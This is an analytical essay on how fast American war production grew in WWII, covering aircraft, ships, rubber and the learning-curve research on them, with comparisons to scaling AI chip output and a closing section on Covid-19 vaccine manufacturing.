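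Synthetic rubber output levelled off almost as abruptly as it had risen. The annual rate was 638,000 long tons in the first quarter of 1944, 796,000 in the second and 804,000 in the fourth. In the first half of 1942, planners had set a target of about 805,000 tons of capacity, so growth ended roughly when the plants they had ordered were working. Process industries tend to grow this way because each plant adds a large block of output when it opens. The multipliers from those months are therefore little help in predicting growth the following year.

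### Were the American rates exceptional?

Tank production clearly grew faster in the United States than in Britain or Germany, but the low American starting point accounts for much of the difference. Britain made 1,400 tanks in 1940 and Germany made 1,450. Over the rest of the war, each averaged between three and four times its 1940 output per year. The United States averaged about 60 times its 1940 output, and in 1943 alone it made more tanks than Germany did in the whole war.

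A fairer comparison starts in 1942, when the base was no longer small. The War Production Board estimated the value of combat munitions at American prices:

| | 1942 ($ billion) | 1943 ($ billion) | 1944 ($ billion) | Growth, 1942 to 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.5 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 2.1× |
| Other Allies, including Britain and the Soviet Union | 24.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 1.3× |
| Germany, Japan and their allies | 25.3 | 29.0 | 27.0 | 1.1× |

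The enemy figures are wartime estimates and may be far from accurate. Still, the three groups started from similar levels, and American output grew much faster.

The United States had resources in reserve that the other combatants had largely used up. *Public Spending as an Engine of Growth and Equality* (Mason and Bossie, 2020) estimates that the armed forces, war industries and government absorbed about 13 million additional workers, of whom some five million had been unemployed and eight million had been outside the labor force. No enemy bombed American factories, and raw materials were plentiful. Gropman argues on these grounds that there was no production "miracle", and adds that Germany raised its productivity more than the United States did. The American multipliers are still real, but a country without similar reserves would be unlikely to match them.

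Synthetic rubber is a partial exception because the United States did not pioneer it. According to the CIA's *The Rubber Position of the Soviet Bloc*, the Soviet Union had a synthetic rubber industry well before Western countries did. American output overtook Soviet output during the war. Starting late may have helped, since American companies could use processes that had already worked abroad.

### Small bases, failed ramps and simple products

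Liberty ships are the clearest example of how a small base inflates a multiplier. Yearly deliveries rose by similar amounts in 1942 (590 ships) and 1943 (641 ships), but the multiplier fell from 85 to 2.1. AI chip production already has a large base, so the relevant wartime multipliers are those from after output had become substantial. For the products in the first table, these range from about 1.2 to 2.6, or up to 3.3 for rubber in 1944.

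The choice of products also biases the table upward, because people remember the ramps that succeeded. Total munitions output helps correct for this because it includes the slow programs as well as the famous ones. At constant prices it rose 3.7-fold in 1942, 1.8-fold in 1943 and 1.1-fold in 1944, an average of 1.9-fold a year. Even this total leaves out the materials that went into the weapons. Steel output rose only 8% between 1941 and 1944. Copper refining peaked at 8% above its 1941 level, then lost almost all of that gain. Copper mines had raised their output early in the war but couldn't sustain it because they lacked skilled workers, machinery and developed ore. As part of the rubber program, the government also tried to get natural rubber from guayule, a desert shrub, but obtained very little.

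Most of the growth in munitions came from redirecting the economy toward war production. War spending rose from under 2% of national output in 1939 to 40% in 1944, while total industrial production grew by 45% between 1941 and 1944. It had grown by 38% in peacetime between 1921 and 1924, though that period began in a recession.

Finally, planners chose products that factories could make quickly. They accepted a slow ship, the Liberty, because its simple design was easier to build in large numbers, and tire makers accepted a common rubber formula. A chipmaker could also make more chips by choosing an older, easier design, but each chip would do less computing, so total compute would grow by less than the number of chips.

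## How long it took from funding to peak output

American aircraft output peaked in March 1944, 46 months after President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes and 45 months after the first large appropriation that followed. The dates below come from the production chapters of The Army Air Forces in World War II.

| Date | Event | Months from Roosevelt's call |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1938 | Britain and France begin ordering American military planes | about −25 |
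| 16 May 1940 | Roosevelt calls for 50,000 planes | 0 |
| 13 June 1940 | Congress passes the first large aircraft appropriation | 1 |
| August 1940 | War Department has signed contracts for only 33 planes | 3 |
| 8 October 1940 | Congress changes the tax and profit rules | 5 |
| 30 October 1940 | Air Corps has let contracts for 18,641 planes | 5.5 |
| February–March 1941 | Companies sign contracts for four new bomber plants | 9–10 |
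| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; none of the new combat-plane plants has delivered a plane | 19 |
| End of 1942 | Government has provided nearly all the plant capacity it will need | 31 |
| March 1944 | Monthly aircraft output peaks | 46 |

Most officials expected production to rise faster than it did. In July 1940 American and British representatives set a tentative goal of 12,899 military planes over the nine months to April 1941, but *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives actual output as 6,933. William Knudsen, the General Motors president who had taken charge of defense production, was more accurate when he warned in the spring of 1940 that 50,000 planes would take two and a half years. Judging by the yearly totals, factories reached that number in the second half of 1942, at or a little ahead of his date.

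### Foreign orders and the head start they gave

Between the spring of 1938 and the outbreak of war in September 1939, Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American planes, mostly trainers and models that the Air Corps, the AAF's forerunner, considered out of date. American law then barred arms sales to countries at war until Congress lifted the embargo that November. In March 1940 Roosevelt agreed to let Britain and France buy the newest models, even though this would delay deliveries to the Air Corps. They ordered about 6,000 combat planes in April and May.

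By the end of June 1940 Britain and France had also committed $72 million to extending American plants and speeding up production, and Britain added $51 million by the following February. Their orders roughly quadrupled US capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the American program began.

*The Army Air Forces in World War II* judges that this foreign money brought peak American output forward by as much as a year. The history doesn't show how it reached that figure, but floor space allows a rough check. Foreign money paid for about 6.3 million square feet at the ten main airframe and engine companies. All American airframe, engine and propeller plants together added 12.3 million square feet in 1940, so at that pace the foreign orders saved about six months of building. The orders also gave companies practice in making military planes, which floor space doesn't measure, so a year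 seems plausible as an upper limit.

The peak came 46 months after Roosevelt's call, but the industry had already begun to expand to fill foreign orders. Without those orders, the peak might have come as late as 58 months after the call.

### The contract standstill of 1940

In the summer of 1940 the War Department had money for planes but could not get companies to sign contracts. Seven weeks after Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 planes, the department had bought 33. Its officers had been ready to negotiate since 15 June.

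One obstacle was the legal limit on profits from military aircraft, which Congress lowered from 12% of cost to 8% on 28 June. Manufacturers refused to sign contracts, arguing that they couldn't estimate their costs while wages and material prices were likely to rise and they were still learning to mass-produce new models.

They also objected to the tax treatment of new factories. They estimated that existing law would make them deduct the cost of a plant over 16 to 20 years. The United States was not yet at war, and if the emergency ended after two years, they would own empty factories with most of the cost still to deduct. They asked to deduct it over five years, or less if the emergency was shorter. For a $10 million plant, that would raise the yearly deduction from about $500,000 to $2 million.

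Roosevelt and the military services considered the industry's tax request reasonable and pressed Congress to grant it, although many people thought the industry was on strike against the government. The October law allowed the five-year deduction and replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits. By the end of the month the Air Corps had placed all the orders that Congress had funded since June, although some manufacturers with profitable British contracts were still in no hurry to take on more work.

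The standstill delayed contracts by about four months but probably delayed production by less. The major manufacturers agreed at the end of July to start expanding. In mid-August the War Department authorized them to buy materials, tools and jigs (the frames that hold parts in position during assembly) before they had signed contracts. These purchases cost more than the new buildings.

### Who would own the plants

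Even with the new tax rules, many companies and banks were unwilling to pay for factories that might have no use after the war. A manufacturer that wanted to own its plant could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. A manufacturer could also borrow under a contract that required the government to repay the full cost within five years and usually take over the plant. Most often, the government built the plant itself through the lender's subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, and leased it to a company to run.

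By February 1941 the government had put almost ten times as much into new plants as private investors had. From 1940 to 1945 it provided 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants. Government funding also helped expand aluminum production. Critics had accused Alcoa, the main American producer, of expanding too slowly. Once the government's Defense Plant Corporation offered contracts with substantial profits and little risk, Alcoa began building, and output tripled between 1941 and 1943, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff recount in *The Paradox of Planning* (1996).

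The government could have started sooner. In September 1939 Henry Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, proposed 20 government factories at $7 million each that could together build 24,000 planes a year. The larger aircraft companies disliked the idea because they feared new competitors, and little came of it. Companies signed the contracts for the four new bomber plants about 17 months after Arnold's proposal.

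Deciding where to put those plants and how many to build also caused delays. Roosevelt approved the bomber program in November 1940 with two plants in mind. The War Department wanted new factories at least 200 miles from the borders, while manufacturers wanted to stay near their skilled workers. In December a further study found that two plants could not produce the planned number of bombers, so planners raised the number of plants to four and brought in car companies to make large sections of the planes. It took three to four months to go from Roosevelt's approval to signed contracts, even though the government was paying.

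### From construction to full output

*The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives average lags for different kinds of project. The slowest plants took about three and a half years from the start of construction.

| Project | Average months to full operation |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Switching a working plant to another type of plane | 28 |
| New engine plant | 23 |
| Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 |
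| Expanding a plant already in production | 21 |

A new assembly plant needed 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane and another 13 to reach full operation. Converting an engine factory took about as long as building one because the special machinery took as long to make as a new building. Switching a plant to a new type of plane took 28 months, but the plant lost less production than that suggests because it usually kept making the old type for much of that time.

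Despite these lags, aircraft output tripled in 1941, before any of the new combat-plane plants had delivered anything, because established factories handled the early production. Twelve large prewar plants, with their extensions, made more than half of all airframe weight from 1940 to 1944. New assembly plants, most of which reached full operation in 1943, made a little over a third.

The government could have shortened the learning period with "educational orders", small contracts that let a company practice making an unfamiliar weapon before a war, but it hardly used them for aircraft. The War Department asked Congress for these orders from 1927, and Congress agreed only in 1938. The Air Corps received no money for them until 1940, partly because aircraft companies didn't want carmakers to learn their business. Most of its share came in 1941, when Ford, Chrysler and Hudson were already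 preparing to work on bombers.

### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant, west of Detroit, was the most famous of the new factories. *Chronology*, a dated list of events at the plant and in the surrounding area, gives a fairly exact timeline. The Air Corps issued letters of intent for B-24 bombers on 21 February 1941, and Ford broke ground on 18 April. The plant produced its first bomber on 10 September 1942, almost 17 months after groundbreaking, close to the average for a new assembly plant.

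Raising output after that took longer. According to The Henry Ford museum's online exhibit *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, the plant built only 56 planes in 1942. It built 37 in January 1943, 146 in April 1943 and 453 in April 1944, when it was finishing one every 62 minutes of working time.

Accounts differ on the peak. The *Chronology* puts it in March 1944, while *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives 428 planes in August 1944, fewer than the museum's figure for April. Some of the disagreement may come from the kits of parts that Willow Run shipped to other plants for assembly. These dates put the peak 35 to 40 months after groundbreaking and 18 to 23 months after the first bomber.

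The need to train and house workers was one reason for the slow start. The plant had more than 22,000 employees in June 1942, three months before the first bomber, and had to teach many of them their jobs. It stood on farmland 35 miles from Detroit, with no existing highway or streetcar line. In May 1942 federal officials announced plans for a permanent town of 6,000 homes, but they cut the number to 2,500 in August and switched to temporary buildings in October. The first public housing for the plant's workers opened in February 1943, five months after the first bomber.

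Ford had also designed the plant to build one fixed model of bomber, but the government kept changing the B-24. The Henry Ford, a museum with ties to the company, stresses the cost and delay of adjusting the assembly line each time. The museum may favor this explanation because of those ties, but the AAF's official history also accepts that many of the difficulties were beyond Ford's control. Ford still had problems of its own to fix. In April 1943 it agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers, and that September AAF procurement officers seriously suggested that the government take over management.

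Employment at Ford's Willow Run plant peaked at 42,506 in June 1943. A year later the plant had a third fewer workers and was producing far more bombers. Ford was planning for 650 planes a month when the government cut its orders in the autumn of 1944, so the plant may never have reached its physical limit.

Unlike Willow Run, the New Orleans plant that the AAF funded for the boatbuilder Higgins produced almost nothing. The AAF spent more than $23 million on it, and Higgins finished only two cargo planes before the war ended. Averages for plants that reached full operation leave out cases like this one.

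### The program of 1917–18

The United States had tried a crash program to build aircraft once before. Congress voted $640 million for military aviation in July 1917, three months after the country entered the First World War and less than 16 months before the armistice.

Engine production went fairly well. Car companies built more than 13,000 Liberty engines, a new standard design, before the fighting stopped. Aircraft production was much slower. The main American-built combat plane was the DH-4, a British design that manufacturers had to adapt to the Liberty engine and to American production methods. It first flew in combat in August 1918, about a year after the appropriation, and fewer than 2,000 reached France before the armistice. American squadrons flew mostly French planes.

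Contemporaries treated the program as a scandal, and investigators found plenty of waste and confusion, but it also had very little time. By October 1941, sixteen months after the appropriation of June 1940, none of the new combat-plane plants had delivered a plane either. The second program had a stronger industry to build on and several more years to finish.

### Scarce materials and the feasibility dispute

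New factories and the weapons they made competed for the same metal. At first the government rated contracts by importance, and suppliers had to fill the higher-rated ones first. Officials had a strong incentive to give their own projects the top rating, A-1, and contractors could pass ratings on to their suppliers. Soon so many orders carried an A-1 that the rating did little more than let contractors look for materials. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, and later they added still higher ratings.

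The government had ordered more than the economy could produce, and new ratings could not fix that. Landon-Lane and Rockoff trace the first statement of this "feasibility problem" to a March 1942 memo by the economist Simon Kuznets. Kuznets and Robert Nathan, who chaired the planning committee of the War Production Board, argued for lower targets. If every program went ahead at once, shortages would determine which ones finished, and the country could end up with new factories but no metal to supply them. The Army's head of supply, General Brehon Somervell, doubted that such estimates were precise enough to justify cutting military orders. In the autumn of 1942, around the time Roosevelt reduced the aircraft goal, the military chiefs accepted lower targets for 1943.

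In November 1942 the Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, a rationing system for steel, copper and aluminum. The Army, the Navy and other agencies reported how much of each metal they needed. The Board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency a share. Each agency had to fit its programs to its share, and it divided the metal among its main contractors as numbered allotments, which worked like ration tickets. Contractors passed these to subcontractors, who sent them to the mills with their orders.

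An allotment was for a definite quantity, unlike a priority rating. In the last quarter of 1943, for example, agencies requested 19.6 million tons of carbon steel when the expected supply was 15.4 million, and the Board granted about 85% of the amount requested.

### Did the Controlled Materials Plan speed up production?

Many historians have credited the plan with rescuing the mobilization. The most influential, Eliot Janeway, pointed out in 1951 that munitions output had almost doubled between 1942, before the plan, and 1943, when it took effect. Hugh Rockoff once shared this view, but he and John Landon-Lane later questioned it after looking at monthly figures.

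The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime maximum by then. Statistical tests for changes in trend show that growth in total output sped up in January 1942, right after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. They show no acceleration when the plan took effect.

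Metal was also no longer very scarce. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminum output in October, and agencies didn't hand out all the carbon steel the Board had allotted them for the third quarter. In aircraft production, the office that distributed certain aluminum parts overstated its needs and avoided the plan's required cuts for about two quarters. By the time it stopped, aircraft output was two months from its peak.

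This is convincing evidence that the plan did not start the surge in output, but weaker evidence on whether it helped keep production high. In the regressions, the plan's estimated effect was positive for every group of munitions except aircraft, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Lower targets may also have helped end the metal shortages, in which case the feasibility dispute did more for production than the rationing system that followed.

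Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the delay in munitions output may simply have been the time it takes to build and start up factories. The aircraft lags fit this well. A plant that broke ground in April 1941 and took the average 31 months would have reached full operation in November 1943, close to the peak for most types of munitions. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush, with high profits and wages drawing in companies and workers. But the comparison understates the government's role, because private investors had been unwilling to pay for most of the plants.

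### Which delays money and authority could shorten

Money worked fastest on delays caused by financial risk. After Congress changed the tax and profit rules, the Air Corps finished placing its orders in about three weeks. The Defense Plant Corporation then removed most of the remaining risk of owning a factory. Foreign money probably saved the most time, between six months and a year, because it arrived early.

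The government's power to give orders helped most with the car industry. No carmaker wanted to convert its factories while its competitors went on selling cars, so the government first paid for new plants and then ordered the whole industry to stop making passenger cars after 31 January 1942. By June 1942, 66% of the carmakers' machine tools were doing military work, though the companies had claimed that only 10 to 15% could. Some of this speed came from preparations in 1941, but money alone seems unlikely to have made every company stop at once.

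After Pearl Harbor the AAF also put plant construction on a 24-hour schedule and paid the extra cost. That must have saved some time, though no figure shows how much.

New assembly plants took an average of 13 months to go from their first plane to full output, and money and authority did little to shorten that time. Willow Run took at least 18 months, despite government money and constant attention from Washington. Companies had to train workers, correct tools and adjust to design changes while the plant was already running.

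The overall lag depends on which endpoint is used. Individual plants took 21 to 31 months on average from the start of construction to full operation. Thirty-eight months after Roosevelt's call, total national munitions output had come within 14% of its maximum, and aircraft output peaked at 46 months. If the amount of AI compute sold each year kept growing at its current rate, it would be about 11 times larger after 31 months.

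## Statistical studies of why wartime plants became more productive

A new aircraft plant took about 13 months to get from its first acceptable plane to full output, and the labor needed to build each plane fell steeply over that time. Economists have argued for decades about why, and the answer affects how quickly chip production could grow. If labor fell because workers and managers gained experience, a faster ramp would itself have made each plane easier to build. If it fell because plants received better equipment, an industry would need that equipment before it could make similar gains. If methods were improving with time regardless of output, a faster ramp would have done little to raise productivity.

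### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of how the cost of an airplane fell as a company built more of the same model. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line. Economists call this relationship Wright's law, or the learning curve:

hours per unit = *a* · *X*^*b*

Here *X* is cumulative output, the number of units made so far; *a* is the labor needed for the first unit; and *b* is a negative number that determines how fast labor per unit falls. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the hours per unit by 2^*b*. On an "80 percent curve" that factor is 0.8, which makes *b* about −0.32. A 16-fold rise in cumulative output is four doublings, so hours per unit fall to 0.8^4, or about 41%, of their starting level. If the first plane took 100,000 hours, the 16th would take about 41,000 and the 256th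 about 17,000.

A small starting base speeds up learning, just as it inflates production multipliers. A plant that has made 10 planes and builds another 1,270 doubles its cumulative output seven times, and on an 80% learning curve its hours per plane fall by 79%. A plant that has already made 10,000 planes and builds the same 1,270 cuts its hours per plane by only 4%.

Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, fitted the curve to the B-17 bombers Boeing built at its main Seattle plant. The five planes Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. The fitted *b* is −0.47, so hours fell by 28% with each doubling.

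Researchers have found similar curves for ships, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors. But a close fit can't show why productivity rose. Cumulative output can only go up, and many other things also rise during a ramp, including the amount of machinery and the number of months managers have had to fix problems.

### Experience, equipment and the flow of work

The Liberty ships became the standard example of learning from experience. Between December 1941 and December 1944, the labor needed to build one fell by 55%, more than the reduction of about a third that Naval Gazing gives. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed much of the improvement to what individual workers and whole yards had learned by building ships. Both the workers the yards hired and their managers were new to shipbuilding, so they had a lot to learn.

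Rapping pooled data from 15 shipyards and estimated how a yard's output depended on its labor, capital and cumulative output. Cumulative output had a strong effect even after he allowed for the passage of time, and time had no significant effect. His measure of capital was weak because he had no figures for cranes or welding machines. He used the number of ways, or hull berths, which hardly changed at any yard once it was open.

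Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found from the Maritime Commission's records that the equipment around the ways had changed a lot. At Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, the money the Commission approved for building the ways and their supporting facilities was only about a third of total investment. The Commission approved a bigger prefabrication plant and more welding equipment after the yard had laid 19 keels, and heavier cranes after 50. Capital rose with cumulative output, so a study that left out most of the capital would attribute the capital's effect on productivity to experience.

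Thompson notes that each large investment at Calship directly followed an unexpected expansion of the shipbuilding program, such as the one after Pearl Harbor. This makes the timing hard to attribute to learning, though experience may still have influenced what the yard bought. If managers knew which cranes to buy only because they had built ships without them, experience would still be an underlying cause of the productivity gains.

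Measuring from the first ships also exaggerates the improvement. Calship laid its first keel while much of the yard was still under construction, and that ship took 1.73 million labor hours, compared with 475,000 for the yard's last Liberty. Thompson estimates that the inefficiency of roughly the first dozen ships might explain half of the wartime productivity growth. Some of the remaining gain came from lower quality. The ships that yards built with the least labor were also more likely to crack.

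In this draft Thompson concluded that almost nothing was left for learning to explain. In the article he published in 2001, he claimed only that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new capital data and that part of the measured gain came from lower quality. The milder claim is easier to accept because the draft's detailed accounting covers a single yard, and even for that yard it does not show how much the managers had learned about using their new equipment.

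Another study of the Liberty yards points to the same problem with cumulative output. Mishina reports that Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that only about 3% of a yard's accumulated knowledge remained after a year, and that worker turnover explained little of the loss. It seems unlikely that yards lost knowledge so quickly while they were still building the same ship, so cumulative output was probably in part a proxy for something else.

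Added capital can't be the main explanation for the productivity gains at Boeing's Seattle plant. Boeing had 69% of its wartime investment in place by the end of 1941 and 96% a year later, but hours per plane kept falling until August 1944. The number of direct workers peaked at about 21,000 in February 1942 and then stayed near 17,000. Boeing designed the plant's equipment and methods for 75 bombers a month, but it delivered 362 in March 1944.

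Practice on the job also explains little of the productivity gain. The skilled men who had built the early B-17s enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with whoever it could find. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, so most of the workforce had little factory experience when the plant reached its best performance.

Mishina concludes that the gain came from how managers organized the flow of work. The number of planes under construction at any time equals monthly output multiplied by the months each plane spends in the building. In late 1942 a B-17 spent about 1.48 months in the building. At that speed, delivering 362 a month would have required about 536 planes in progress. In 1944 each plane spent 0.48 months inside, so the same output required only 174. Boeing got planes through faster by dividing them into smaller sections that more people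 could work on at once, and by making parts that fitted the first time. Assembly took about 80% of direct labor, and much of that had gone into correcting parts that didn't fit. Boeing also built up a large staff to plan production and track parts.

Mishina's statistical case rests on what happened after production peaked. When Boeing cut B-17 production in 1944, cumulative output kept rising, so Wright's law predicted that labor hours per plane would keep falling. Instead they rose to 21,357 by December. Mishina therefore turned to a different measure, the highest monthly output the plant had ever reached, which rises only when the plant sets a new record. When the equation included this measure, cumulative output had no significant effect.

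That is good evidence that simple repetition did not produce the gain at this plant. But the plant was converting to the larger B-29 at the time of the cutback, which could have disrupted B-17 work and hidden any further learning. By contrast, the labor needed to build each unit of one Ford armored car kept falling even after monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, report that Mishina's rejection of cumulative output as an explanation doesn't hold across their much larger collection of wartime products.

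### Using war demand to separate cause from effect

In peacetime, falling costs can be a cause of higher output as well as a result of it, so a product can appear to have a learning curve even if experience has no effect on its cost. Suppose a product's cost falls 5% a year only because of advances in other industries. Demand would grow 10% a year at a constant price, and each 1% price cut adds 1% to sales, so sales grow 15% a year. If that growth is steady, cumulative output also grows about 15% a year, and a graph of cost against cumulative output on logarithmic scales has a slope of −5/15, or about −0.33. This is almost exactly the slope of an 80 percent learning curve. The economist William Nordhaus made this criticism of learning curves in 2014, using a more general version of the same model.

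When output grows steadily, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in nearly a straight line over time. Adding a time trend to the statistics therefore doesn't solve the problem, because no method can reliably separate the effect of cumulative output from the effect of time.

War demand helped Lafond and colleagues with both problems. The armed forces ordered planes and trucks because they needed them at the front, and they put speed of delivery ahead of price, so low costs had much less influence on how much factories made. Costs could still have had some influence, because efficient companies could hope for repeat orders and the military may have preferred the cheaper of two similar weapons. Output also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so the time trend and cumulative output moved differently enough for the researchers to estimate their effects separately.

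The authors assembled 152 monthly series on labor per unit: 124 for aircraft at particular plants, 5 for ships and 23 from Ford's archives, mostly for motor vehicles. They also matched production records for 523 munitions products with an early and a late unit cost for each, and used ten indexes of contract prices. Experience and the time trend each explained about half of the average fall in costs. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion.

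If the split applied to the 80 percent curve above, experience would account for only half of the fall in hours on a logarithmic scale. A 16-fold rise in cumulative output would then cut hours to 64% of their starting level instead of 41%, and the rest of the reduction would come only with time. The split is an average across products, and the cost of some fell steeply with experience while the cost of others hardly changed. "Experience" here also covers anything that grows along with a product's output, which could include research and better machinery. The study therefore makes it likely that higher demand lowered costs, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Rapping, Thompson and Mishina over how.

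*Learning by Necessity*, a 2023 working paper by Ethan Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, covers 61 aircraft plants and 83 aircraft models. Counting each model at each plant separately gives 204 production lines. For each line, Ilzetzki measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital used, and adjusted it for how intensively the plant used its capital.

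Officials tended to send orders to the plants that they expected to deliver fastest, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of orders on productivity with the effect of productivity on orders. Ilzetzki avoids this problem by using an instrument, a variable that affected a plant's orders but was unrelated to how well the plant was run. For a line making fighters, the instrument is the number of fighters that all other American plants made that month. When commanders wanted more fighters and fewer bombers, orders rose at every fighter plant, whether or not it was well managed.

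Productivity rose by about a third of a percent for each extra percent of demand. If that held for large changes, a doubling of demand would raise productivity by 26%. The size of the effect is uncertain, since Ilzetzki (2021) gave 0.2% in slides on an earlier draft, which would mean 15% for a doubling. In a discussion of a still earlier version, Chodorow-Reich (2021) warned that demand, utilization and productivity all affect one another, and that such tight labor markets are rare.

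More surprisingly, Ilzetzki finds that the gain over the following year was 60 to 100% larger in plants that were already using their labor and capital heavily. A plant with spare capacity can meet new orders by adding a shift, but a plant without it must find a better way to work, which Ilzetzki calls "learning by necessity". The busiest plants sent more of their work to outside suppliers and had less trouble with absent workers than plants with spare capacity. There is also suggestive evidence that they were quicker to replace craft methods with production lines. The abstract of the published paper, Ilzetzki (2024), reports the same pattern.

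These gains didn't extend to American manufacturing as a whole. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, or about 11% in all. Both results can be true because a factory's productivity first falls and then recovers when it drops a familiar product for a new one, and a study that follows one bomber from its first delivery measures only the recovery. Field (2018) adds in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that wartime mass production had little relevance even for the American economy after 1945, because the country never again made that mix of products under those conditions.

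### Slack in 1940 and 1941

In 1940 the United States had millions of unemployed people, and its aircraft plants were using only about 40% of their estimated capacity. Much of this slack was gone by the time the country entered the war. Economists disagree about the unemployment rate, but Ilzetzki describes the economy as close to full employment by late 1941 and cites an estimate by Gordon and Krenn that it had no excess capacity that year. Conditions still differed widely between regions and plants, so Ilzetzki could compare busy plants with ones that had spare capacity.

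Most of the growth in aircraft output came after 1941. Measured by airframe weight, output rose 3.7-fold from 1940 to 1941, while the country was putting idle resources to use, and then another 12-fold by 1944. Idle resources therefore can't account for the whole ramp. They mattered most at the start, before the new plants were ready.

But an industry can keep growing in a fully employed economy as long as it can take what it needs from elsewhere. Aircraft companies tripled their number of airframe workers between January 1942 and November 1943 by drawing people from outside the labor force and from civilian industries. Chipmakers could probably recruit more people this way, but they would find it much harder to obtain chipmaking machines, because no civilian industry has a large stock of them to give up.

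This also limits how far Ilzetzki's result applies to a chip industry that already runs at full capacity. The busiest aircraft plants improved the most, but many of them still had craft methods to replace and work they could hand to suppliers. A modern fab has no such changes left to make, and no wartime plant shows how much productivity would rise under pressure in such a factory.

### From labor hours to yield

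Wages made up 60% of the cost of an airframe, according to an estimate that Mishina cites, so halving the labor hours would have cut the cost by about 30%. In a fab, machines do most of the work. If wages were 10% of a chip's cost, a purely illustrative figure, halving the hours would save 5%. It would also add little to output. Aircraft companies were short of workers, so they could use every hour saved on one plane to build the next, but a fab limited by its machines makes the same number of wafers even if it needs fewer technicians.

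Learning in a chip factory therefore mainly raises the yield of working chips. This increases output without new machines, much as Boeing gained by making parts that fitted. But yield can't go above 100%. A new production line that improves from 50% to 80% gets 1.6 times as many working chips from each wafer, and can then gain at most another 25%. Boeing, by comparison, cut its hours per plane by a factor of nine. The largest yield gains come early in the life of a new fab, as its engineers find and remove the causes of defects.

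Boeing's other improvement, moving work through the building faster, would probably help a fab less. The Seattle plant was short of floor space, so finishing each plane sooner made room for another. If a fab's scarcest machine already runs day and night, moving wafers between machines faster will shorten the wait for finished chips but won't add many to monthly output.

Some direct evidence on learning in chipmaking comes from DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Irwin and Klenow, who found that companies benefited strongly from the production experience of other firms, including foreign ones. Experience with one generation of chip helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Newcomers might therefore catch up faster than their own output would suggest, but manufacturers would have to repeat much of their learning with each new generation.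 These chips were far simpler than today's AI processors, so the results are only a rough guide.

If Ilzetzki's estimate applied to chips, a doubling of demand would raise productivity by 26%, about what a fab with an 80% yield would gain by eliminating every defect. Doubling output would still take about 59% more labor and capital, and in a fab already running at full capacity, most of this would have to be new machines.

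## Vaccines, artillery shells and drones since 2020

Supply chains are longer now than in the 1940s and many products are harder to make, so a modern economy might be unable to repeat the wartime ramps at any price. Recent programs give a partial test of this. The United States ordered Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 before anyone knew whether they worked. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Europe tried to make many more artillery shells, while Ukraine built up a drone industry during the war. Vaccine output rose much faster than US aircraft output had in the 1940s, and US shell output rose much more slowly.

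### Vaccine orders before the trials ended

A company normally waits for clinical trial results before it pays for large-scale production. Operation Warp Speed, which the US defense and health departments launched in May 2020, took over much of the financial risk of vaccine failure so that companies could start production during the trials. By November 2020 the government had made awards to six companies covering 600 million doses, at an estimated $12.8 billion, according to *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. US regulators authorized the first vaccine, Pfizer's, on 11 December.

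The terms depended on what each company needed. Pfizer agreed to supply 100 million doses at $19.50 each, and would be paid only after regulators authorized the vaccine and the company delivered the doses. Moderna needed cash sooner, so it received $430 million for trials and development, then a $1.2 billion production contract that paid as it met milestones, even without authorization. Moderna could also earn an extra $3 per dose if authorization came by the end of January 2021.

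Backing six candidates meant paying for some that would arrive late or never. The first production contracts with the six companies totaled about $8.75 billion. Slightly more than half of that was in contracts with AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines still had no US authorization at the end of March 2021.

Companies released an average of 8 million doses a week between December and mid-February, and 24 million a week between 22 February and 29 March. Weekly releases therefore tripled within about two months, though production had only recently begun. Almost all of the increase came from Pfizer and Moderna. Regulators authorized Janssen's vaccine on 27 February, and it made up only 1.2 million of the 21.1 million doses that the government distributed in an average week in March. Doses count as released only after they pass quality checks, so some of the increase may come from doses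 made earlier.

Warp Speed still missed its original target of 300 million doses by January 2021. At 8 million a week, companies would have released about 55 million doses by the end of that month. The total had reached 226 million by 29 March. Officials promised enough vaccine for all 265 million American adults by the end of May, and GAO calculated that this would require weekly distribution to rise by another 59%. Vaccinations peaked in April and then fell as fewer people came forward, so later US figures are a poor guide to what the factories could have made.

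### Contract manufacturers and priority ratings

Navy Captain Brian Durant, the program's manufacturing lead, told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that when the program began, the United States lacked the capacity to make vaccines at the necessary scale and speed. The companies got most of that capacity by adapting existing drug plants. Pfizer used its own plants. Moderna hired the Swiss manufacturer Lonza to make its vaccine in bulk, and Baxter and Catalent to put it into sterile vials.

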